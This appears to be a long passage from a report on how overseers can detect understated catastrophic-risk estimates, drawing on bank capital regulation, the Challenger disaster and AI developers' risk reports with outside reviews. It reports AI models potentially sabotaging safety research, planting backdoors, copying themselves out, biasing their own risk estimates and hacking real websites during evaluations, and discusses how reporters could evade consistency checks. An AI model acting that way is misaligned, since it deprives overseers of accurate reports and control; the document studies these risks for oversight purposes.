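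An overseer can detect understatement more reliably from several reports than from one. Suppose honest estimates follow a bell curve around the panel's median on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If the overseer sets its threshold to flag 5% of honest reports, it will catch a single tenfold understatement only 26% of the time. If the developer makes seven tenfold understatements and its errors are independent, the overseer can catch the pattern 84% of the time by averaging the gaps on the logarithmic scale, with the same 5% false alarm rate.

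An honest forecaster's errors aren't independent of each other. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. If half of the variation between honest reporters comes from a lasting tendency towards optimism or pessimism, averaging will catch at most 41% of tenfold understatements, however many reports the overseer collects. A long series of low figures shows that the developer is more optimistic than the panel, which would also be true of many honest developers.

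The overseer can correct for lasting differences in optimism by checking whether the gap between a developer's estimates and the panel's changes with the stakes. An honest but optimistic developer's estimates should be about as far below the panel's when little depends on the report as when a major launch does. With seven low-stakes and seven high-stakes reports, the overseer would have an 84% chance of catching a developer that understates the risk tenfold only when the stakes are high. Economists have made related comparisons between banks that rate the same borrower. As with the consistency checks that vary the stake, a developer can pass by understating the risk equally in all its reports.

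The gap between the developer's and the panel's risk estimates could grow with the stakes even if the developer is honest. High-stakes launches often involve the newest models, which the developer knows more about than the panel does. People may also sincerely convince themselves that a profitable launch is safe. Giving the panel the developer's evidence would help with the first problem, and outside evaluators such as METR get some of this evidence when they review a developer's risk report. For the second, the overseer could raise the developer's high-stakes estimates by the usual gap instead of punishing the developer. This would correct the approval decision whether or not the developer was lying.

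### Comparing the steps of a risk model

An overseer can often learn more by asking how the reporter arrived at its figure. A risk model breaks a disaster into steps and estimates, for example, how often someone attempts an attack, how likely the attempt is to get past each safeguard, and how much harm follows. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, reviews these models. One approach estimates each step from past data, then asks experts how much an AI system's test results should change the estimate. A simulation combines the estimates and their uncertainties into a total. Another approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each factor affects the probabilities of others, to estimate the chance of crossing a risk threshold.

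Suppose a serious attempt has a 1 in 5 chance of happening, a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the safeguards and then a 1 in 20 chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 1 in 1,000. The developer could report 1 in 10,000 by claiming that only 1 attempt in 100 gets past the safeguards. Outside testers could check that claim with 35 staged attacks and reject it if at least two succeed. They would catch the understatement 88% of the time and wrongly reject a true claim 5% of the time. Testing the total risk in the same way took about 3,550 actions.

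The developer can make this harder by spreading the understatement evenly across the steps, so that each looks about half as likely as it is. Testers would then need about 140 staged attacks to have an 80% chance of catching the false figure for the safeguards.

The same applies if outsiders can only offer opinions. Assume their estimates of the total vary by a factor of ten, as before, and this variation comes equally and independently from the three steps. With a 5% overall false alarm rate, checking the total catches a tenfold understatement 26% of the time. Checking the steps separately catches it 37% of the time if it is all in one step, but only 17% of the time if the developer spreads it evenly across them. So it makes sense to compare both the steps and the total.

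A trial of AI assistance in biology shows how measuring one step can narrow disagreement. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues had expected 27% of those with access to AI models to complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. After the forecasters learned the results and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together. The median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, because the trial left the other steps untested.

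Jackson and colleagues recommend using such trials to validate parts of a risk model. They also suggest building several models on different assumptions. If the models disagree, comparing them can show which assumptions matter most. This would help an overseer narrow a dispute about total risk to a specific question, such as why a developer thinks its safeguards are ten times as reliable as outsiders do.

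Even if a developer includes every step and estimates each one honestly, the total can be too low. Most current risk models treat the steps as independent, although Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. If each of two safeguards fails 1 time in 10, both fail 1 time in 100 if the failures are independent, but 1 time in 10 if they always fail together. A developer could therefore cut its estimate tenfold by assuming independence, without misstating either failure rate. In a model with ten quantities, someone would have to check 45 pairs for dependence.

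Risk models also cover only some of the ways a disaster could happen. Workshop participants warned that many current models may therefore give only a lower limit on the risk, which is a poor basis for showing that a system is below a threshold. A developer could lower its total estimate by leaving out a scenario, so an overseer needs to compare the lists of scenarios as well as the numbers.

Some developers of risk models use AI systems to simulate experts, because few people understand both AI and a field such as virology. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated, and that more capable systems may strategically bias their answers. An agent that biases its own risk reports could also bias the estimates it gives as a simulated expert.

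They also expect strong commercial and geopolitical pressure on developers to present low risks. Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and independent evaluators to use their own information to challenge those models. Participants generally favoured sharing broad findings widely but restricting detailed scenarios and numbers to trusted technical bodies, since the details could help attackers. An overseer checking for understated risks would have to be one of those bodies, because a developer can publish the full structure of its model and still understate one of the numbers.

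## Field evidence from banks and the Space Shuttle

Large banks have reported their own risks to regulators for decades. The Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from many countries, sets international standards for how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under its rules, banks could use their own models to estimate the risk of their trades and loans, and riskier assets required more capital. A bank short of capital therefore had a reason to report less risk than it believed it had. Trading losses and loan defaults are common enough for researchers to compare these reports with what happened afterwards.

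### Value-at-risk and the backtest

A bank reports the *value-at-risk* of its trades, a loss that it should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. If the figure is $50 million, the bank should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Each such day is a *breach*. Regulators multiply the figure by the square root of 10 to convert it to a ten-day loss, which gives $158 million, and then by at least 3, so the bank must hold at least about $474 million in capital.

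The multiplier depends on a backtest that counts the bank's breaches over the past year.

| Breaches in the past 250 trading days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.0 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.0 |

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng explain in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017) that a bank in the yellow zone must also show that its model is sound. In extreme cases, regulators can stop a bank in the red zone from using its model.

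If a bank's daily results follow a bell curve and it reports a value-at-risk 20% below the true one, it should expect about eight breaches a year instead of two or three. The backtest would put it in the yellow or red zone about 90% of the time, compared with 11% for an honest bank. No test of a 1 in 10,000 risk could do nearly as well with 250 outcomes.

The capital penalty is mild, though. Eight breaches raise the multiplier to 3.75, but regulators apply it to a figure that is 20% too low, and 3.75 times 80% is 3.0, so the bank's requirement only rises to what an honest bank's would have been all along. The bank keeps what it has already saved, so any deterrence has to come from the extra scrutiny.

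JP Morgan's multiplier rose to 3.5 in 2025, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. The bank had lost a combined $188 million on two breach days in the second quarter, its third successive cluster of breaches. Bankers blamed the volatile markets that followed new US tariffs. The backtest can't show whether they were right, because a breach looks the same whether a bank understated its risk or the market moved unexpectedly.

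### More breaches when capital is short

To separate these explanations, Begley and colleagues examined when breaches happened. Their data covered 497 bank-quarters (one bank in one quarter) from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should average 0.63 breaches in a quarter with 63 trading days. The banks averaged 0.54, so their reports look slightly cautious overall. But the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006, rose to 1.52 in 2007–2009 and fell to 0.15 in 2010–2013.

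The researchers then compared breaches with each bank's equity, meaning its shareholders' capital as a share of its assets. New capital is most expensive for banks with little equity, so they have the most to gain from reporting low risk. After a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches the next quarter, over twice the overall average. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to understating value-at-risk by roughly 20%. The effect was larger at banks with big trading businesses and after a fall in the bank's share price.

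Riskier trading can't explain this result, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk and still breach it on only 1 day in 100. A permanently poor model can't explain it either, because the researchers compared each bank with its own average. They also compared banks within the same quarter, which removes the effect of shocks that hit every bank equally. The main remaining innocent explanation is that a bank's model got worse just as its capital fell, as might have happened at a bank unprepared for the 2008 financial crisis.

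They addressed this possibility by using the jump in the penalty scale. An honest bank averages a little under one breach a quarter, so a bank with three or fewer in the past three quarters can expect to finish the year in the green zone and has a reason to report cautiously. A bank with four or more expects to land in the yellow zone anyway, so it has less reason to avoid another breach. This incentive changes abruptly between three breaches and four, but the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to. Among banks with two to seven recent breaches, those above the threshold averaged 2.48 breaches in the next quarter, almost five times the 0.50 among those below it. The researchers found no meaningful effect when they repeated the test at artificial thresholds.

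This test rests on few cases, since only 24 of its 445 bank-quarters were in the yellow group. Breaches also come in clusters, because a model that has not yet adjusted to a turbulent market tends to fail repeatedly. A bank with five recent breaches would therefore probably have more future breaches than a bank with two, even if both were honest. When Begley and colleagues adjusted for equity and for differences between banks and quarters, the gap shrank to a little over one breach a quarter.

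Most of the evidence also comes from the financial crisis. The effect of equity was indistinguishable from zero in the analysis that excluded mid-2007 through the end of 2009 and kept the adjustments for bank and quarter. This fits deliberate understatement, because capital was scarcest during the crisis, but honest models were also most likely to fail then. The results make deliberate understatement a likely cause of the overall pattern but don't show which banks did it.

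Begley and colleagues suggest that regulators compare each bank's breaches with the average for all banks in the same quarter. A market shock should raise every bank's count, so a bank far above the average is more likely to have understated its risk. They also suggest making the penalty depend on how scarce capital is, because a bank that badly needs capital today may accept a larger capital requirement later, when raising money might be cheaper or the shortfall might have passed.

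### Different estimates for the same borrower

Banks report the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Banks that lend to the same firm are estimating the same event, so researchers can compare their estimates directly. *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared estimates for large loans that several banks had made jointly, and found that banks with less capital reported lower risks.

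Their earlier working paper, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covers 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Across whole loan portfolios, estimates of default risk differed by as much as 1 percentage point between banks with low and high capital. A difference that large could change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

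Plosser and Santos tested whether banks with little capital gave lower risk estimates because they were more tolerant of risk, or because they chose loans that they sincerely considered safer than other banks did. A bank's estimates fell relative to other banks' when its own capital fell, which a fixed attitude to risk would not explain. The link also held for banks that had arranged the loans, which were less free to pick only the borrowers they liked. It was stronger for private companies, about which there is less public information to contradict a low estimate.

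The median estimate can be wrong, a limitation that also applies to panels of AI forecasters. On average, only 2.4 of the reporting banks held each loan, so the median could be the midpoint between two estimates. Plosser and Santos measured which banks reported less risk than others, but didn't check how many borrowers defaulted.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared banks' risk estimates with actual defaults on German loans. In a 2016 version of *The limits of model-based regulation*, they found that the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. The 2021 version gives averages for 2008–2012. For loans where the bank's estimate helped set its capital requirement, banks reported a default risk of 1.8%, but 2.6% of the loans defaulted. For loans still under the older rules, where the estimate did not affect capital, the same banks reported a risk of 2.6%, but 2.2% of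 the loans defaulted.

German banks moved loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. A firm could therefore have loans from two banks, one under each set of rules. Comparing the two banks' estimates resembles the consistency check in which an AI agent is asked for the same estimate with and without a stake in the answer. For the same firm in the same year, estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower than those that didn't.

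Banks understated risk most, in proportion, for the loans they reported as safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest reported risk, banks put the chance of default at 0.06% on average, but 0.53% defaulted. This is close to the tenfold understatement in the running example. Behn and colleagues calculate that the capital requirement for the uncollateralized parts of all the affected loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher if it had been based on actual default rates.

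Honest errors could explain some of the gap in the safest group, because loans whose risk was underestimated are more likely to be sorted into that group. But honest errors should also make the estimates for the riskiest group too high, and defaults there were still 1.2 times the estimates.

Interest rates provide better evidence of what the banks believed. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on the loans with the lower reported risks and 7.9% on the others, and the difference also appeared when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same firm. The sample with interest rates was small, and rates can reflect more than default risk. Still, a bank that believed its lower estimates would have had little reason to charge more. Similarly, Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks' risk estimates explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged. Those banks seem to have set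 rates using information that they left out of their risk reports.

Behn and colleagues considered a more innocent explanation, the winner's curse. If several banks honestly estimate a firm's risk, the most optimistic one is most likely to win the loan, so each bank ends up with borrowers whose risk it has underestimated. The higher interest rates suggest that this is not the full explanation. Another clue is that the understatement came mainly from new loans, for which the supervisor had no earlier figure to compare, while banks did not lower their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they stress that even unconscious understatement left the banks with too little capital.

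The two studies differ on which borrowers' risk was understated most. Behn and colleagues found more understatement for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found that low capital led banks to lower their estimates more for risky ones. Both explain their results by the same capital formula, in which a small change in default risk changes required capital most for safe borrowers. A bank therefore saves the most capital for a given understatement on a safe loan, and has to understate the risk of a risky loan by more to save the same amount. Since the formula can account for either pattern, neither adds much to the evidence of motive.

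### Understating risk through the choice of method

A bank can lower its reported risk estimate without falsifying any data, because it chooses how to simulate its losses, how much past data to use and how to weight that data, and several choices may be defensible.

Suppose the typical daily swing in a $1 billion portfolio was 1% for 33 months and has been 2% for the last three. If the bank estimates volatility from three years of data and assumes a bell curve, it gets a value-at-risk of $26 million. With one year of data it gets $31 million, and with only the last three months it gets $47 million. All three figures are calculated correctly from real data. If the market stays turbulent, a bank that reports $26 million understates its risk by 44%, but it can defend using three years of data by pointing out that longer histories usually make estimates more stable.

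Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, collected data on these choices by hand. Reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the length of the holding period and the amount of historical data. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods, and banks that used a more lenient simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported lower risk.

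Begley and colleagues found indirect evidence of the same behaviour. Banks normally report a higher value-at-risk after a volatile year, but they raised it less when they had little equity. We would expect this if struggling banks chose assumptions that reduced the effect of recent volatility. However, the result was only marginally significant, and the researchers could not see the banks' models.

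This makes shading harder to prove. An investigator can show that a bank lied by finding that it believed one number and reported another. But a bank that picks the most favourable of several accepted methods may never calculate the less favourable number, like an official who avoids learning about a danger. The choice of method can still leave evidence if the bank switches methods when its capital falls, or uses a stricter one for its own decisions.

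### How regulators responded

The Basel Committee agreed on tighter rules in 2017. It raised the minimum default probability that a bank may use, gave more detailed instructions for estimating risk, and limited how far a bank's own models can reduce its total capital requirement. Once countries have fully phased in this limit, the requirement cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. The European Central Bank also began a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations.

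The limit on the total is probably more useful than the minimum probability. The minimum for most company loans is 0.05%, which is below the 0.06% average that German banks reported for their safest group, so a bank could still report 0.06% for loans that default almost ten times as often. The limit on the total restricts how much a bank can gain from all its low estimates combined, so it works even if no one finds the understated ones.

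In March 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed going further, with new capital rules for the largest US banks. According to the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026), these banks currently calculate their requirements under two frameworks and must meet the stricter one. The proposal would leave a single framework with standard methods. It would also eliminate the approaches that rely on banks' internal models, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

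Under proposed rules, banks could still use their own models for trading risk, but only with a supervisor's approval. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), any trading desk whose models were not good enough would have to use the standard method. Schroeder reported in *Bowman* (2026) that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote on the rules by the end of the year.

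The proposal would keep internal models for trades, where estimates can be checked against new outcomes every day, and remove them for loans, where it takes much longer for defaults to show that an estimate was bad. Standard formulas also have drawbacks. The original Basel rules required the same capital for all loans in a broad category, which encouraged banks to pick the riskiest and most profitable ones. Regulators who stop relying on a bank's estimate also lose what the bank knows about its borrowers.

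### The Space Shuttle

Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, people within NASA disagreed about how likely such a disaster was. In an appendix to the report of the presidential inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

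Feynman also compared estimates of the probability that the main engines would fail. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, and NASA's own engineers said 1 in 300. Engineers at the company that built the engines said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000. Those with a greater stake in the programme's success gave lower estimates, although four estimates are too few to establish a pattern.

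He offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to protect their funding by assuring the government of NASA's reliability, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The evidence did not settle which was true. One NASA document argued that the chance of success must be close to 100% because the Shuttle carried people, which suggests that some officials treated a safety goal as an estimate.

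The flight record could not have corrected the managers' estimate in time. The Shuttle completed 24 flights without a loss before the *Challenger* disaster. The chance of this was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and nearly 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, so the record slightly favoured the managers. After the loss on the 25th flight, it favoured the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to 1.

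Later analysis found that the engineers had been too optimistic as well. In 2011, Hamlin and co-authors at NASA used lessons from the whole programme to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. They estimated a risk of about 1 in 10 around the time of *Challenger*, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Nobody could have detected the engineers' error from the flight record up to *Challenger*, because 24 safe flights followed by a loss is about equally likely at 1 in 10 and at 1 in 100.

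An inquiry that treated the engineers' figure as correct would have fixed most of the managers' understatement but still accepted a figure about ten times too low. Comparing the two groups' estimates reveals only where they disagree, so it can't detect a danger that both have missed.

### What carries over to AI

The bank studies suggest that an overseer should judge a developer mainly by the reports it makes under pressure. Banks' value-at-risk figures were accurate or cautious in most years but understated risk when capital was scarce. A developer could similarly report honestly on minor releases for years, then understate the risk of a release it needs to survive, and its average record would still look good.

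Developers also have as much freedom as banks in choosing methods. A developer can decide which tests to run, how hard to push a model to show dangerous abilities, and how to convert test results into a probability. An overseer could require the developer to commit to these choices before seeing the results and to explain any later change. Interest rates have no obvious counterpart, because a developer may not put a price on catastrophic risk anywhere in its business.

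Catastrophic AI risk has produced no outcomes against which to check reported estimates. Even with about 31,000 trading days and roughly 270 breaches, Begley and colleagues could not fully rule out honest modelling errors. If value-at-risk had been defined as a loss that banks should exceed on 1 day in 10,000, accurate reports would have produced about three breaches in the entire dataset. A single bank would have had one about every 40 years. An AI developer's models also change much faster than a bank's loan book.

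An overseer could still backtest an AI developer on near misses. For example, the developer could state a number of blocked dangerous commands that its agents should exceed on only 1 day in 100, and the overseer could count the days that exceed it. This would test whether the developer's forecasts of ordinary failures stay accurate when a launch is at stake. It would reveal little about catastrophes, because it ignores the size of each breach. A bank with two breaches a year can likewise pass its backtest whether it loses slightly more than its value-at-risk on those days or enough to become insolvent.

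## AI developers' risk reports and their outside reviewers

AI developers also assess their own risks, and they usually decide for themselves whether those risks are acceptable. A reassuring assessment makes it easier to release a model or keep using it inside the company. The public record of these assessments is short and contains few numbers.

### Ratings in words

Anthropic has published the most risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) assessed the risk that the model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". They called the document a risk report because it described the level of risk as they saw it, without claiming that the risk was below a level fixed in advance.

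Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety rules, made these reports regular, with a new one due every three to six months. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to keep its models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In the reports, Anthropic now explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It therefore doesn't have to keep risk below a fixed number, but a low risk rating still supports a decision to continue.

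In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated four risks. Anthropic rated the risks from sabotage by its models, and from their help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from new kinds of weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty". It concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society.

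The rating for sabotage, which Anthropic later called misalignment, has changed over time:

| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | First regular report | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Update for the model Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Mid-2026 | Release document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Remains" low |
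| August 2026 | Second regular report | Low, up from very low |

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that terms like "very low" and "low" have no strict definition. A developer that believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 and one that believes it is 1 in 10,000 could both honestly write "very low", so a developer's private estimate can change tenfold while its public one stays the same. An overseer also can't apply a scoring rule or a backtest to a word. Anthropic had already described the risk as low in its release document, *Claude Fable 5*, but about two months later it announced a rise to "low". Perhaps it had used the word loosely the first time, or perhaps its estimate had already gone up.

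According to thezvi, Anthropic estimates a 1 to 10% chance that a given group attempts to make a new kind of biological weapon, a 1 to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per decade for each group, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. With ten such groups, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range of estimates that Anthropic discusses. These figures are more useful than a verbal rating because a critic can dispute each one, as thezvi does. But the high end is 400 times the low end, so a developer could still favour whichever end suits it.

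### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mainly published documents that accompany a model's release and describe its test results. Both companies sort models by capability. OpenAI asks whether a model's abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity are "High" or "Critical", and Google DeepMind checks models against "critical capability levels". These categories trigger safeguards, but they don't indicate how likely a catastrophe is.

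Outsiders who can use a model can test claims about its capabilities more easily than claims about its overall risk. The burden of proof also affects a developer's incentive to test thoroughly. Weak testing helps the developer if a model is assumed safe until tests show a danger, but not if the developer must rule the danger out. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

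A developer can also publish its safety document late or not at all. Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* describes two cases from spring 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety document because it did not consider it a frontier model, and Google published its document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI developers' general safety policies against risk management standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them.

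Outsiders have had to make their own assessment to compare risk across companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, stated that the companies had not withheld anything important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. In its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI hoped that other developers would adopt risk reports like Anthropic's, but noted that these still rely largely on self-reporting.

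### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) sets out the structure of its argument about misalignment. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from its models' misaligned behaviour. It distinguishes deliberately engineered misalignment from misalignment that emerges naturally in training, and lists eight pathways from the second kind to catastrophe. For example, a model might sabotage safety research, hide backdoors in code for later models to use, or copy itself to outside computers.

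Anthropic then considers three types of misalignment that could lead down these pathways. Some misalignment is already known. The rest is unknown, and could be pervasive, meaning that it appears across a broad range of inputs, or could appear only in particular contexts. For each type,

risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
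|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and limited to some contexts | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

Most of these ratings depend on the same claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to act against oversight without leaving evidence. The lack of evidence of sabotage is a good sign if that claim is true, but Anthropic acknowledges that several ratings would be wrong if it is false.

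It is also unclear how Anthropic's ratings of individual risks combine into its overall rating. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so thezvi argues that the overall rating could never have been better than "low". Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low. If Anthropic gave probabilities instead, readers could check how the risks add up.

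Anthropic gave uncertainty as its reason for raising the rating, and in a later release document it attributed the change to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The late discovery is evidence about the last factor in the formula, because monitoring that misses such incidents may also miss worse ones.

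Anthropic had asked its model Mythos 5 to review a draft of the report, with access to internal documents and staff messages. The review, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The published rating therefore didn't reflect a single estimate shared by senior staff. If the other side had prevailed, Anthropic would have published "very low", and many of its senior staff would have believed it. The higher rating is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't habitually understate risk, although a lower rating would have been awkward because the incidents were already public.

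### The survey behind a "very low" rating

METR's review of the February report, released in May 2026, gives the most detailed outside account of how a developer reached a rating. It covers the section on automated research, which concerns the risk that models able to do the work of AI researchers could speed up progress faster than anyone can manage. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of this ability that the results were no longer very informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

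METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey's most important question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents who put the chance at 40% and at 0.1% would both have chosen it. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen that answer straight away, the survey would have shown only that each put the chance below 50%.

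Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, although five had first given a different answer. It had contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR said it would be more accurate to report that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer, and it expected Anthropic to revise the text.

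METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up with only some respondents can lower a result. Suppose each respondent is unsure and has a 5 in 16 chance of giving one of the higher answers each time they are asked, regardless of their earlier answer. If Anthropic asks only the five again, on average 3.4 of them will switch to the lowest answer, which cuts the expected number of higher answers from five to 1.6 even though everyone answered honestly. If it also asks the other 11 again, on average 3.4 of them will switch the other way, and the expected number will stay at five.

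METR noted other features of the survey that could have pushed answers down. The title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter set of safeguards, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, an error that could push answers up or down. In an earlier METR trial, programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

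The survey question was also too narrow, because it was only about whether models could replace a whole researcher. Models might run all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, and progress could accelerate dramatically without any such replacement.

A developer makes many choices in producing a risk estimate, and each may be defensible, as when a bank chooses among accepted ways to model its losses. If the wording of a question, the choice of respondents and selective follow-up each lower the estimate by a little more than half, together they lower it about tenfold. As with the banks, there may be no hidden higher estimate for an investigator to find. METR's recommendations would reduce this freedom, including neutral wording, more respondents, a "<1%" option or free choice of percentage, and a description of how long each person had used the model.

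In its summary of the review, METR (2026) called the evidence in Anthropic's report, including the survey, inadequate and said that on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

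METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreed with Anthropic's rating mainly on the evidence Anthropic supplied, but argued that Opus 4 might be capable of simple misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and again agreed, but wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

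This is better evidence about what a model can do than about rare disasters, because many people will have tried to get the most out of the model. But it comes too late to inform the decision to release, and it may never come for internal models. The August report covers a model Anthropic calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company does not plan to release. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements. A reviewer of an unreleased model depends almost entirely on what the developer provides.

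### An error that changed a rating

The August report also corrected one of February's ratings. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with models to provide training feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious messages, so the usual review process had no record of them to check.

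Anthropic later had an AI model search the conversations for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, but finding none in a sample of 30 is consistent with as many as 34 cases among the 378. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have been hired for this kind of exercise.

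In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of weapons as very low but not negligible. It now says the risk at that time was low, and that it had failed to consider the feedback platforms.

The evidence suggests an honest error. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself, corrected the rating upwards, and gave a technical explanation of why nobody had noticed. A developer that had been hiding the failure would have had little reason to publish it, and The Next Web found that no competitor had published anything comparable. This doesn't prove what every employee knew in February. But if the staff who wrote the rating believed that the filters were on, they accurately reported what they believed and still understated the risk.

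A probe, a consistency check or an interview would not have caught this, because the people who wrote the report believed what they had written. An outside tester could have found the gap in an afternoon by sending a forbidden question through a contractor's account. Anthropic also concluded that similar failures were now more likely than it had thought, which is a reason for any developer to allow for unknown errors when it states a risk. If a regulator punished every corrected rating as though it were shading, developers would have reason to stop looking for such errors.

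### Who may look, and what they may publish

When METR reviewed the automated research section, Anthropic could require redactions or veto publication of the review, but it did neither. The veto still makes a favourable review weaker evidence, because a developer could block harsh reviews and allow only kind ones. METR was free to say throughout that it was conducting a review, which limited this danger because people would have noticed if none had appeared. In its first review, METR also had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and its methods would not have withstood a developer that was trying to game them.

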